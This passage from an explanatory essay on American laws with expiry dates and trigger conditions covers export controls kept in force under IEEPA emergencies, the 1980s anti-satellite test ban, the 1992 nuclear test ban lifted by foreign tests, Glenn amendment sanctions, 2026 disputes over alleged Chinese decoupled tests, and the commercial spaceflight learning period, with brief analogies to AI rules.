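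Judge Raymond Randolph dissented, summarising the majority's position as "The statute has expired but its legislative history is good law." He compared the act's legal force to that of the Sedition Act of 1798, and objected that a president could not turn expired legislation into an existing statute by signing an order. IEEPA did not mention the export act, and the 1977 committee report referred to preserving regulations but not to confidentiality.

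Randolph was more persuasive about the wording of the disclosure law, which requires a statute. The majority's ruling had a more acceptable result, since exporters had submitted their data believing it was protected. But if a court will treat an expired rule as still in force because Congress probably wanted to keep it, an expiry date loses much of its effect.

The yearly renewals did little to replace the periodic review that the House committee had wanted. Each year the president decided whether he still needed the power he was using. The six-monthly report for August 2002 to February 2003, which the House printed, referred readers for details to reports that the Commerce Department was still producing under the expired act. Some experts told the Congressional Research Service that renewing emergencies in general had become a formality. By July 2020 presidents had declared 59 emergencies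 under IEEPA, and Congress had never tried to terminate one.

### A permanent act with a moving list

The Export Control Reform Act became law on 13 August 2018 and has no expiry date. Congress passed it as part of the annual defence bill, which also included new rules on foreign investment. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that the act wrote long-standing Commerce Department policies into statute and required no change to the existing regulations. Much of what Congress made permanent was therefore a system that officials had run under emergency orders for most of the previous 24 years.

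The act handles technological change differently, through a continuing process in which several departments must identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The public gets notice and a chance to comment before the technologies become subject to licensing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (2018). Officials can therefore add a technology unknown in 2018 without a new vote in Congress, and the controls on older technologies have no expiry date. However, the review covers technologies and does not require anyone to consider whether the law itself still works, which Congress was supposed to do each time the 1979 act expired.

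American controls on exports of advanced AI chips rest on the 2018 act. Because the act is permanent, a foreign government cannot wait for it to expire, as it might have hoped to do with the old one. But the executive can loosen controls under the act as easily as tighten them, so a foreign government may still get individual rules changed. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended restrictions on listed companies to firms that they own by half or more, then suspended the new rule within two months, during trade talks with China. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), the department postponed the rule until 10 November 2026.

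In late 2026 the act remains in force, and Congress is still adjusting it. A 2025 amendment requires the Commerce Department to report annually on sensitive exports, and Jones Day's *New Legislation Expected to Increase Oversight of U.S. Export Controls* (2025) expects this to bring more scrutiny to licence applications. Penalties are again an issue. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) told Congress in February that its maximum fine, about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, was too low to deter smugglers, since breaches of the separate arms export rules can cost about $1.2 million each. The Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025) describes a November 2025 bill that would match that figure and allow fines of up to four times the transaction's value. A permanent law can also become outdated, and because this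 one has no expiry date, Congress has no deadline for voting on changes to it.

The emergency declared in 2001 is also still in effect. Congress did not repeal three sections of the 1979 act, including sanctions for spreading missile technology and chemical or biological weapons, and directed the president to keep applying them under IEEPA. Presidents have therefore kept renewing the emergency, including in 2025 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, 2025) and in August 2026, 25 years after it was declared (U.S. House of Representatives, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, 2026). That same month, the president also renewed a separate emergency, declared in 2023, over countries of concern that are advancing in sensitive technologies, partly with the help of American investment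 (Federal Register, 2026).

### Which lapsed laws find a rescuer

Export controls stayed in force after their statute expired because every president from Reagan onwards wanted to keep them and had a second law broad enough to do so. That protection was more durable than the savings clause that allowed Section 702 surveillance to continue after the section expired in June 2026, because a president can renew an emergency indefinitely.

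The case also complicates the distinction between laws that grant powers and laws that impose limits, because export controls both give the Commerce Department a power and restrict what companies may sell. An exporter who disliked the restrictions gained little by waiting for them to expire, since the government enforcing them had strong reason to find another legal basis.

An AI company waiting for the invented licensing rule to expire on 1 January 2030 would be in a stronger position. A president who wanted to keep the rule would need a power over training inside the United States, and IEEPA covers only transactions with some foreign interest. He might stretch IEEPA to cover domestic training. The Congressional Research Service observes that few transactions today lack a foreign element, and a large developer probably has foreign investors or customers. But the company would sue, and it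 could cite *Quinn* and *Micei*, in which courts refused to let an emergency order do what IEEPA does not authorise. If the president welcomed the rule's expiry, its supporters could not use emergency powers to keep it in force themselves.

A limit on the executive is even less likely to continue under another law once it lapses. When a weapons-test ban expires, the president has little reason to look for another law that would stop him from testing. He might keep to the old limit as a matter of policy, but he could drop that policy without anyone's approval.

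Foreign governments therefore have to read an expiry date in an American law differently depending on whether the law restrains the American government itself. A Soviet trade official would have been wrong to expect American technology to go on open sale when the 1979 act expired, and could have found the reason in the 1977 House report. When the law does restrain the American government, it is safer to assume that the restraint will end on the printed date.

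## The 1980s ban on anti-satellite tests that a Soviet test would have lifted

From December 1985 to October 1988, American law barred the armed forces from testing a new anti-satellite missile against any object in space. Congress renewed the ban each year, and a single Soviet test would have lifted it early. Congress had earlier required only that the President certify certain things about his own policy, which he did without difficulty.

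### Two weapons and a Soviet pledge

The American weapon was a small homing device, shaped like a tin can, on top of a two-stage missile. An F-15 fighter carried the missile to high altitude and released it. According to *Antisatellite Systems*, an Air Force history, the device found its target with an infrared sensor, steered with small rocket motors and destroyed the satellite by crashing into it. Its main intended targets were Soviet satellites in low orbits that could locate American ships and troops for attack.

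The Soviet weapon was older and cruder. A large rocket put it into orbit, where it manoeuvred towards its target and exploded nearby. *A United States Antisatellite Policy for a Multipolar World* (Hunter, 1995) counts twenty Soviet tests of the weapon. Ten tests between 1976 and 1980 had a success rate of 30 percent, and the last test, in 1982, failed. The Pentagon nevertheless considered the system operational, while the American missile had not yet hit a target.

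This imbalance had already complicated talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that a time-limited halt could have favoured the United States, because it would have stopped Soviet tests in space while American engineers carried on with research on the ground. An indefinite test ban might have left the United States permanently behind.

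In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. A Soviet text circulated through the United Nations calls this a unilateral moratorium on launches, which would last only as long as other countries also refrained. Western military experts noticed that the United States planned to test its own missile within weeks, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Andropov's space vow cautiously welcomed*. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the Soviet Union might want to create propaganda, hold back a technology in which Americans would excel, or obstruct President Reagan's plans for missile defences in space.

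### A condition the President could always meet

In 1983 Congress refused money for tests against objects in space unless the President certified that he was trying in good faith to negotiate a ban and that national security required the tests in the meantime. The following year the House of Representatives voted for a much stricter amendment by George Brown, a California Democrat, which barred such tests until the President certified that the Soviet Union had carried out one of its own. Al Gore, then a congressman, widened the condition to cover a test by any foreign power, an idea that Congress later used in its nuclear test ban.

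The Senate preferred to make testing conditional on the President's certification about American policy, and its version largely prevailed in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1985. Before a test, the President had to certify that the United States was seeking in good faith the strictest limits on anti-satellite weapons that were verifiable and consistent with its national security. He also had to find that testing was necessary to avert "clear and irrevocable harm" to national security, would not gravely and irreversibly damage the prospects for negotiation, and complied with the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A separate spending law barred any test before March 1985, required 15 days' notice and allowed no more than three tests that fiscal year.

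Reagan made all four findings on 20 August 1985. The accompanying statement (Reagan Library, 1985) also said that a comprehensive ban was neither verifiable nor in the national interest, and that the government had found no new limits that met the test Congress had set. Critics could reasonably ask what he was negotiating for, but the statute required him to seek only limits consistent with national security, and let him decide which limits qualified. The findings concerned his own intentions and judgement, so they could not be checked against any outside event, and nothing the Soviet Union did could stop him from making them.

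Grier (2009) reports in *The Flying Tomato* that the notice rule delayed the first shot at a satellite by nine days. On 13 September 1985 the missile destroyed an ageing American solar observatory. Some scientists protested because the satellite was still working.

### A condition only the Soviet Union could meet

By then the House had again voted for Brown's stricter version, by 229 votes to 193 on 26 June 1985, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 178*. But in May the Senate had rejected John Kerry's proposed test ban by 51 votes to 35, then voted 74 to 9 to allow three more tests with a presidential certification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Backs Final Tests of Anti-Satellite Weapon*.

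In December, three months after the satellite shot, Congress adopted the House's condition in a large spending law. Section 8097 of *Public Law 99-190* (U.S. Congress, 1985) forbids using money from "this Act or any other Act" to test the American weapon against a target in orbit "until the President certifies to Congress" that Soviet forces have carried out a similar test. The Soviet test had to occur after 3 October 1985 and involve "a dedicated anti-satellite weapon".

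As under the trade law of 1810, the President had to certify that a condition had been met, but this time the condition was a Soviet test, which had either happened or not. Americans had already counted twenty such tests, so Congress could reasonably expect to learn of another. Reagan wanted to resume American testing, which gave him a strong incentive to certify a Soviet test if he could. The Soviet Union did not test its weapon again, and he never made the certification.

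The condition covered only a "dedicated" anti-satellite weapon. *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (White House, 1987) lists other Soviet systems that might harm a satellite, including nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow and two high-powered lasers. Testing these would probably not have lifted the ban, since the Soviet Union had designed them for other purposes. The administration argued that an anti-satellite treaty would be hard to define and verify because systems built for other purposes could also threaten satellites. Congress avoided much of that difficulty by choosing one recognisable event as its condition, but this left the Soviet Union free to develop the other systems.

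### Shooting at stars

The American side of the ban had a gap too, because it applied only to tests against objects in space. When Congress passed the ban, the Air Force had been planning to fire at target balloons in orbit. The Air Force decided instead to have the missile's sensor lock on to the infrared heat of stars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*. It had tried this once before, in November 1984, and judged that test only a partial success. In August 1986 an F-15 fired the missile at a distant star, and the Air Force declared the test successful (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

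Tests aimed at a star, which the ban allowed, could show how the missile's sensor coped with the heat of flight, but not whether the missile could hit a target. Peace Magazine (1986) doubted that such tests would ever give the Air Force enough confidence in the weapon. That June, GAO's *U.S. Antisatellite Program* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, found that testing against targets was vital to the programme. In March 1987 an Air Force general, Robert Rankine, said it was "not meaningful" to continue the programme without such tests (Los Angeles Times' *New Space Satellite-Killer Tests Planned*).

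The Soviet Union set a similar condition on its own restraint. In April 1986 the official press agency Novosti warned that if the United States tested an anti-satellite weapon against a target in space, the Soviet Union would "have to end its moratorium", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a ‘Star Wars’ Threat of Own*.

But the United States had already destroyed a satellite seven months earlier. Andropov's pledge depended on restraint by other countries, so the Soviet Union could have resumed testing then, but it did not. A second American shot might have brought a different response, though the Soviet reaction to the first had given Americans some reason to doubt the threat to resume testing.

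### A freeze or a concession

Supporters of the ban thought the two countries had reached a working arrangement without a treaty. In the June 1985 debate, Les AuCoin, an Oregon Democrat, had called the earlier pause in testing "tacit arms control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Satellite Space Test Ban Voted by House*. Peace Magazine considered the new ban the first significant mutual limit on the arms race since the SALT II treaty of 1979. The Federation of American Scientists' *Space Weapons Race* (1983) argued for acting early, because neither country could yet threaten the other's vital satellites and more advanced weapons would be harder to monitor. Brown added that the United States, with forces all over the world, relied more heavily on satellites and had more to lose if both countries could shoot them down.

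Opponents saw the ban as a gift to the Soviet Union. Senator John Warner called Kerry's proposal "a unilateral concession" that would weaken the American position at the Geneva arms talks. Ken Kramer, a Republican congressman, compared it to giving up all your marbles before the game. In a March 1986 statement, the White House said that such unilateral action undermined its negotiators (Reagan Library, 1986). It also objected to leaving Soviet targeting satellites safe from attack. American admirals had disagreed in public about how dangerous those satellites were, and some had testified that a fleet could hide from them or jam them.

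The White House made the best case against the ban in its report of May 1987. It argued that the Soviet Union could safely stop testing because it already had a proven weapon, and would probably go on refraining as long as this served its purposes "by tying our hands". The ban's supporters also expected Soviet restraint to last as long as American restraint did. The two sides disagreed about whether that bargain was worth having.

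Neither country tested against a satellite while the ban was in force, but it is much less certain that the ban caused the Soviet Union to hold back. The Soviet Union had stopped testing after a failed test three years before Congress acted, and it did not start again after the American shot of September 1985. Hunter's study, written in 1991–92, still dated the last Soviet test to 1982. By the time he wrote, the ban had been over for some years, but the United States had also cancelled the missile, so the later Soviet record does not show what would have happened if American tests had resumed.

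The evidence counts against part of the opponents' case about the Geneva talks. The administration told Congress in March 1984, long before the ban, that it had found no further limit on anti-satellite weapons it would accept, and it said much the same in 1987. The ban can hardly have prevented such an agreement when the administration did not want one. It may have weakened the American bargaining position on other weapons, since Reagan had argued in 1985 that American tests could give the Soviet Union a reason to settle "a wide range of issues". Only evidence of how much the missile mattered to Soviet negotiators could show whether it did.

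### Why the programme ended

Congress renewed the ban for fiscal 1987 and 1988, each time for a year. The last version, in section 208 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), named the F-15 missile and provided that a Soviet test would lift the ban only if it took place after 4 December 1987. It also stated that the prohibition "expires on October 1, 1988", so the ban would end then even without a Soviet test.

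The Pentagon had planned three shots at targets in space for late 1988, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci cancelled the programme in February of that year. According to Hunter, he cited the damage done by the test bans. The Air Force history gives both the restrictions and budget constraints as reasons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can*, the online version of Grier's article, lists technical glitches, cost overruns and the politics of arms control.

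Some of the missile programme's problems began before the ban. Its estimated total cost had risen from $1.5 billion in 1982 to $4.1 billion by June 1985, before the missile had been fired at a satellite. In its March 1986 statement, the White House admitted concern about costs and technical problems, but blamed many of them on the ban and on other changes Congress had made to the programme. This was a reasonable argument, because delay is expensive and engineers need target tests to find faults. Congress also sharply cut the money for buying missiles in fiscal 1986 and refused it altogether for the next two years, which would have kept the weapon out of service even if the tests had gone ahead.

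Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that by early 1988 the Air Force had $18 billion less than it had expected for that fiscal year and the next. An over-budget missile that it could neither buy nor properly test was an obvious cut. Carlucci's explanation is therefore credible but incomplete, and it suited an administration that had opposed the ban from the start. The ban probably made the missile impossible to finish on any reasonable schedule, and the missile's cost made it hard to justify.

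In the spring of 1988 Brown tried to make the ban permanent, but the House narrowly rejected his amendment. He suggested that some members feared a permanent restriction, others thought it unnecessary now that the missile was gone, and others trusted Reagan to seek an agreement himself. He also described a strong campaign against the amendment by the White House, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force. The administration soon began a new anti-satellite programme and gave all three services a share in it, which made it harder for Congress to cancel. The Soviet Union had met the American law's condition for nearly three years by not testing, but it had no way to keep the law in force.

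## The nuclear test ban that any foreign test could lift

In 1992, four years after the anti-satellite ban expired, Congress again made a test ban depend on what other countries did. The new ban, on nuclear tests, would end if any foreign state conducted one, and the President did not have to certify anything. India and Pakistan met this condition when they tested in May 1998. The United States has not tested since 1992, but for most of that time the reason has been policy, which a president can change alone.

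### From a pause to a conditional ban

The ban began in an energy and water spending bill that also paid for nuclear tests. The House had voted to stop testing for a year unless the former Soviet Union tested. A Senate committee wanted to let the President approve tests that would make the weapons safer. In the Senate debate of 3 August 1992, reprinted in the Congressional Record, Bennett Johnston argued that most American warheads lacked modern safety features. He added a government list of 32 accidents, many of them crashes of bombers carrying a weapon.

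Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell proposed ending nuclear tests in stages. The government could carry out none before July 1993 and up to 15 from then until the end of September 1996, nearly all of them on warheads with newly installed safety features. It would first have to send Congress a plan and wait 90 days, during which Congress could vote to block the plan. After 30 September 1996 there would be no underground tests.

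Congress kept the three stages but added an exception to the last one, under which a foreign test after September 1996 would end the ban. President George H. W. Bush signed the law on 2 October 1992.

The government never used its allowance of 15 tests. *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban* (Medalia, 2003) records that President Clinton announced in July 1993 that the pause would continue for another year or so, as long as no other nation tested. China tested that October, but Clinton extended the pause anyway in March 1994 and again in January 1995. Between the last American test and the end of July 1996, China tested seven times and France six. Clinton had set the condition himself, so he was free to overlook it, and by then his government was helping to negotiate a worldwide ban.

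That agreement, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), opened for signature on 24 September 1996, six days before the last stage of the American law began. Clinton signed it the same day. That June, the Senate had voted 53 to 45 to set aside a proposal that would have permitted some tests after September if the Senate had not yet approved the treaty.

### One sentence and its gaps

The last stage is a single sentence in section 2530 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2018). It bars the United States from conducting underground nuclear tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date ..."

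A test by any foreign state, even an ally such as Britain, would end the ban. The law does not define a nuclear test or set a minimum yield (explosive force). American politicians disagreed over whether to allow very small explosions. In August 1995 the Senate voted to keep $50 million in a defence bill for hydronuclear tests, which release extremely little nuclear energy. A week later Clinton announced that he wanted the treaty to forbid tests of any size.

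The anti-satellite ban had stayed in force until the President certified a Soviet test. Section 2530 requires no certification, so the ban ends as soon as a foreign test takes place, even if the U.S. government doesn't know about it. The sentence also doesn't provide for the ban to return, even if the country that tested promises never to test again.

The lack of anyone to decide whether a foreign test had occurred could have caused trouble within a year. In late August 1997, officials told the *Washington Times* that Russia might have set off a nuclear explosion on August 16. The administration formally dropped the claim in early November. A Russian test would have ended the American ban immediately, so for about ten weeks nobody outside the government could have been sure whether American law still forbade testing.

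### India and Pakistan meet the condition

India announced three nuclear tests on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Pakistan announced five on 28 May and another on 30 May. These tests were the first since the treaty opened for signature, according to Diamond's *India Conducts Nuclear Tests; Pakistan Follows Suit*. Neither country was the rival that most members of Congress had in mind in 1992, but each was a foreign state that had tested after the law's cutoff date, so by its plain wording the ban ended on 11 May 1998.

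The House had passed a version of the bill that named the former Soviet Union, but Congress chose broader words, which counts against the argument that it meant only the established nuclear powers.

In 2003 Congress moved the sentence into a different statute, and in January 2013 it enacted the sentence again, word for word, alongside a new ban on spending money to stay ready for atmospheric tests. This is a better argument that the ban survives, because legislators do not usually re-enact a prohibition they think is no longer in force. But the 2013 text still counts any foreign test after September 1996, which includes India's. Even if Congress had restarted the ban in 2013, North Korea would have ended it again, since The Wire dates North Korean tests from 2006 to 2017.

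Official analysts appear to take the plain reading. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes the sentence and notes that several foreign states have tested since 1996. It calls the present halt a "voluntary moratorium", which would be an odd term for a legal prohibition. It does not say that the ban is over, and the courts have had no reason to rule on the question while the government is not testing. Anyone who looked up section 2530 without knowing about the Indian tests would think that American law still banned U.S. nuclear tests.

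### Why the United States still did not test

In May 1998 Clinton was trying to persuade the Senate to approve the treaty. On 5 June the foreign ministers of the five established nuclear powers, including his secretary of state, condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests and urged both countries to join the treaty. An American test that summer would have ruined that appeal.

The United States also had little military reason to test. The Indian and Pakistani explosions did not improve Russian or Chinese weapons. In December 1998 the secretaries of energy and defence reported that the American stockpile had no safety or reliability problems that required underground testing. The weapons laboratories had begun to rely on computer models and on subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

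The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Later presidents kept the moratorium anyway, including some who did not want the treaty. Bunn argued in *The Status of Norms Against Nuclear Testing* that norms against testing were already at work although the treaty was unratified. Countries that sign a treaty also generally accept a duty not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect. In 2016 all five established nuclear powers stated that a nuclear test would defeat the test ban treaty's purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

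The United States also has more to lose than its rivals if everyone starts testing. It has carried out 1,054 tests, more than half of all tests in history, and has much better computers for using the results. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued in November 2025 that new American tests would give Russia and China the chance to catch up. Other experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) made the same point.

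The anti-satellite ban had restrained a president who wanted to test. From 1998 to 2025, no president used the freedom to test that India's explosions had given him, so few people noticed that the legal restraint was gone. Congress had no pressing reason to repair the sentence, because the missing ban harmed nobody. The same explosions also triggered a second American law, which Congress began to repair within nine weeks.

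### Sanctions with no way out

The Glenn amendment, named after Senator John Glenn, dates from 1977. Its 1994 version required the President to impose sanctions on any "non-nuclear-weapon state" that exploded a nuclear device. The United States had to end most aid and all arms sales, refuse government credit, oppose international loans and stop American banks from lending to the country's government. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* sets out the text, which settles most of the questions that section 2530 leaves open.

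| | Test ban of 1992 | Glenn amendment as of May 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose explosion counts | Any foreign state's | That of any country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 |
| What counts | "A nuclear test", with no definition | A device designed to release more nuclear energy than a pound of TNT |
| Who decides | Nobody named | The President |
| What follows | The ban ends | Sanctions begin "forthwith", with no provision for ending them |

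Clinton made the required finding about India on 13 May 1998 and about Pakistan on 30 May. He could have delayed the sanctions for 30 days of the congressional session but chose not to, and so apparently gave up a fast procedure by which Congress could have allowed him to waive them. After that, it seemed only a new statute could end the sanctions.

Congress quickly passed the first new statute because the ban on government credit also covered the guarantees that helped American farmers sell abroad. Pakistan was about to buy 365,000 tonnes of wheat through a tender that closed on 15 July. On 14 July, in time for American growers to bid, Clinton signed an act that exempted the Agriculture Department's export financing from the ban until the end of September 1999.

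The administration also interpreted the existing text flexibly. The amendment required it to oppose international loans to Pakistan. In July officials said they would abstain if the International Monetary Fund voted on one, and they counted that as compliance.

Lifting most of the automatic sanctions took three statutes and more than three years. In October 1998 Congress let the President waive several of them for a year, and he used the power on 1 December. A year later it let him waive them indefinitely. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush wanted help from both countries and waived most of the sanctions that remained.

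The threat of sanctions did not stop India from testing in 1998. Pakistan tested two weeks later, even though it had seen what happened to India and the United States had campaigned to dissuade it. Automatic penalties should deter best, since a government cannot hope to talk its way out of them, and the threat may have helped earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* mentions reports that India drew back from a test in late 1995 under strong American pressure. But by 1998 both governments had strong domestic reasons to test, and because the law provided no way to lift the sanctions, American diplomats at first could not offer relief in return for better behaviour.

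### "On an equal basis"

In October 2025, shortly before meeting President Xi Jinping of China, President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", citing other countries' testing programmes. His meaning was unclear, since neither Russia nor China had openly tested a nuclear weapon for decades. By mid-December the Congressional Research Service still could not tell what, if anything, would change. The 1992 law did not prevent new tests, because foreign tests had lifted its ban 27 years earlier.

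Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, gave an explanation in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired. He said Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that breached those countries' own moratoria. He accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said the Chinese army had used "decoupling" to hide its tests. The text of his speech is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026).

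The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which looks after American warheads, explains that decoupling makes a large underground explosion look like a small one to distant instruments. In an ordinary underground test, engineers pack the device tightly against the rock, which carries the shock to those instruments. If they set it off inside a large chamber instead, much less of the shock gets into the rock.

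Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave some details (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). Data from Kazakhstan showed a magnitude 2.75 event, which he thought was very unlikely to be anything but a single explosion. He ruled out a return to the huge atmospheric tests of the 1950s and said American tests would match what China and Russia were doing.

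On 24 March DiNanno told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the government had made "no decision" on what a testing programme would look like, but he did not rule out full underground explosions. He repeated the charges against both countries and said not testing put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada, where the test site is, answered that the government certifies every year that the weapons work without testing.

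Russia and China both deny the charges. GMA News noted that China's ambassador in Geneva did not address the accusation directly at first. China later called the allegations "outright lies", and its Foreign Ministry said the United States was seeking nuclear hegemony, according to CGTN's *China* (2026).

### A tremor in Kazakhstan

Outside experts have been unable to confirm the American account. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no unusual activity in satellite pictures of Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, and no conclusive evidence of an explosion. In mid-February PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that no other government had confirmed the accusation, though the accusation fitted earlier speculation by independent experts.

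Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors the treaty, said its station in Kazakhstan recorded "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart, according to NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test*. He said that the data did not allow a firm conclusion and that his network can identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Its failure to find a test therefore does not rule out a Chinese one. A test of a few hundred tonnes in a large chamber would probably leave about as little trace as these events did.

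The case therefore rests on intelligence that the United States has mostly kept secret, though that intelligence may well be right. Russia and China may read the treaty as permitting very small explosions, as American scientific advisers have suggested, in which case each government could believe it was complying with it.

If India, Pakistan and North Korea had never tested, whether American law allowed a test in 2026 would depend on what happened under Lop Nur on one morning in 2020. The administration would say that the 1992 ban had ended that day. Its opponents would cite Floyd, and a court would have to choose between them or defer to classified evidence. China could do very little to settle the dispute, because it would deny a test even if it had carried one out and would have no accepted way to prove that it had not. The treaty provides for inspections at short notice, but only once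 it is in force, and that still requires ratification by nine countries, including China and the United States.

The anti-satellite ban left much less to argue about, because a Soviet test in orbit would have been hard to hide. Soviet leaders could therefore be fairly confident that the ban would stay in place if they didn't test. India and Pakistan announced their own tests, so those facts weren't in doubt either. When a nuclear explosion can be hidden, a rival loses much of its reason to hold back, because it may be accused of testing even if it doesn't.

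When evidence is disputed, the accuser's aims also have more influence on the conclusion. In 1997 the Clinton administration was about to send the treaty to the Senate, and it dropped its suspicion of Russia within three months. In 2026 an administration that wanted the option to test maintained its suspicion of China despite Floyd's doubts. Both administrations may have judged the evidence honestly, but a foreign government would find it hard to tell.

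Congress could have made the condition easier to check by setting a minimum yield of 500 tonnes, the level that international monitors can detect. But a rival could then have kept testing below that level while the American ban stayed in place, which would have strengthened DiNanno's complaint of a disadvantage. The Glenn amendment's limit is one pound, less than a millionth of that yield. Such a strict limit works when a government announces its tests, as India's did, but it would have been nearly useless against a country determined to hide them.

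Better instruments would narrow the gap. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its detection of decoupled explosions, using seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and chemical tracers. The results will help American analysts, but persuading anyone else is harder if the United States doesn't share the evidence. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes that the nuclear powers agree on technical measures at their test sites to show that they are complying. His organisation and others suggested this in 2005, when some governments called it premature. Shared measurements would matter even more for a trigger tied to AI training, because training produces no seismic signal.

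For now, the remaining restraint on testing rests on mutual threats. President Putin said in October 2025 that Russia would respond in kind if others tested, and American officials say that they would only be matching Russia and China. If each government acts on its own suspicions, all of them could resume testing and blame one another for starting it. By October 2026 the United States had not tested, and Trump said he was discussing denuclearisation with Moscow and Beijing, according to Mediafax's *SUA discută cu Rusia și China despre armele nucleare*. Section 2530 no longer gives other countries any warning of an American test, but work at the Nevada site probably would give them some, because the American government has long planned on needing two to three years to prepare a full underground test.

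## Spaceflight safety rules held back until a date or an accident

An American law of 2004 on commercial spaceflight restrains a regulator, whereas the test bans restrained the armed forces. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not write rules to protect the people aboard private spacecraft until a set date, except to deal with something that has already killed, injured or endangered someone. Congress set the date at December 2012 and has since moved it eight times, most recently to 1 January 2028. A fatal accident in October 2014 met the exception, but the FAA wrote no rule.

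### Flying first, rules later

In 2004 the aerospace company Scaled Composites made the first private flight to carry a person into space, and Congress expected commercial flights to begin soon. According to the news article *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*, legislators did not want to stifle the new business with heavy regulation. They preferred to wait until enough flights had shown which rules were needed, which they expected to take eight years. Companies welcomed the approach. In the House Science Committee's *Space Bill*, Jeff Greason, who ran the small rocket firm Xcor, praised a forerunner of the act for establishing a "fly at your own risk" regime. Recent proposals to suspend state AI laws are based on similar reasoning.

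The *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004* became law in December 2004. One of its findings is that safety standards "must evolve as the industry matures", so that they neither hold back technology nor expose people to avoidable risks.

The main provision is now section 50905(c) of title 51 of the U.S. Code, *National and Commercial Space Programs*. It gives the Secretary of Transportation, who delegates the work to the FAA, a general power to regulate the design and operation of launch vehicles to protect those aboard. But any such rules must "be limited to restricting or prohibiting design features or operating practices that" meet one of two conditions. They must either "have resulted in a serious or fatal injury" to someone aboard during a licensed or permitted commercial flight, or have contributed to an unplanned event "that posed a high risk of causing" one. The FAA must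 describe the incident when it issues the rule. It may propose rules without these limits from 1 January 2028.

The time before that date is usually called the learning period. The FAA can still protect people on the ground, and it sets training and medical standards for crews because a crew's mistakes could endanger the public. Passengers must give informed consent. The company must tell them in writing about the risks and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and they must agree in writing to go.

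### Eight extensions

| Extension became law | New end date | Kind of bill |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2012 | 1 October 2015 | Aviation |
| 30 September 2015 | 1 April 2016 | Short aviation extension |
| 25 November 2015 | 1 October 2023 | Commercial space |
| 30 September 2023 | 1 January 2024 | Stopgap government funding |
| 26 December 2023 | 9 March 2024 | Short aviation extension |
| 8 March 2024 | 11 May 2024 | Short aviation extension |
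| 16 May 2024 | 1 January 2025 | Aviation |
| 23 December 2024 | 1 January 2028 | Defence |

The first extension is easy to defend because by 2012 there was very little experience to learn from. Companies had taken much longer than expected to build their vehicles, as SpaceNews notes. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts 51 commercial human flights under FAA licences or permits by May 2025, more than half of them since 2021.

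Congress wanted the learning period to build up flight experience but set its length in years. If the act had instead lifted the limits after 50 flights, the period would have ended by the spring of 2025 without another vote, and it could not have ended before companies had flown. But legislators would have had to agree on how many flights were enough, which they have never done. The FAA's industry advisory committee has said that regulation should wait until flights are routine and frequent, "which could take decades".

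Only one of the eight extensions came in a bill about space. The May 2024 extension was section 1111 of a 1,083-page aviation act. The previous end date was 11 May, but the act did not become law until 16 May, so for five days the FAA was free to propose any safety rule. It had little chance to do so, because it was still waiting for recommendations that an advisory group was due to deliver that October.

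The learning period complicates the idea that powers get renewed while limits lapse, because it limits a government agency and has stayed in force past eight expiry dates. I think it has lasted because it protects a handful of companies that follow every bill closely, while the people who might want safety rules are mostly passengers who have not yet bought a ticket.

### The SpaceShipTwo crash

On 31 October 2014, Scaled Composites was testing SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane it was developing for the space tourism company Virgin Galactic. The plane's twin tail booms could swing upward by 60 degrees to slow and steady it during the return to Earth. Its designers called this system the feather, and locks held it down until the crew needed it.

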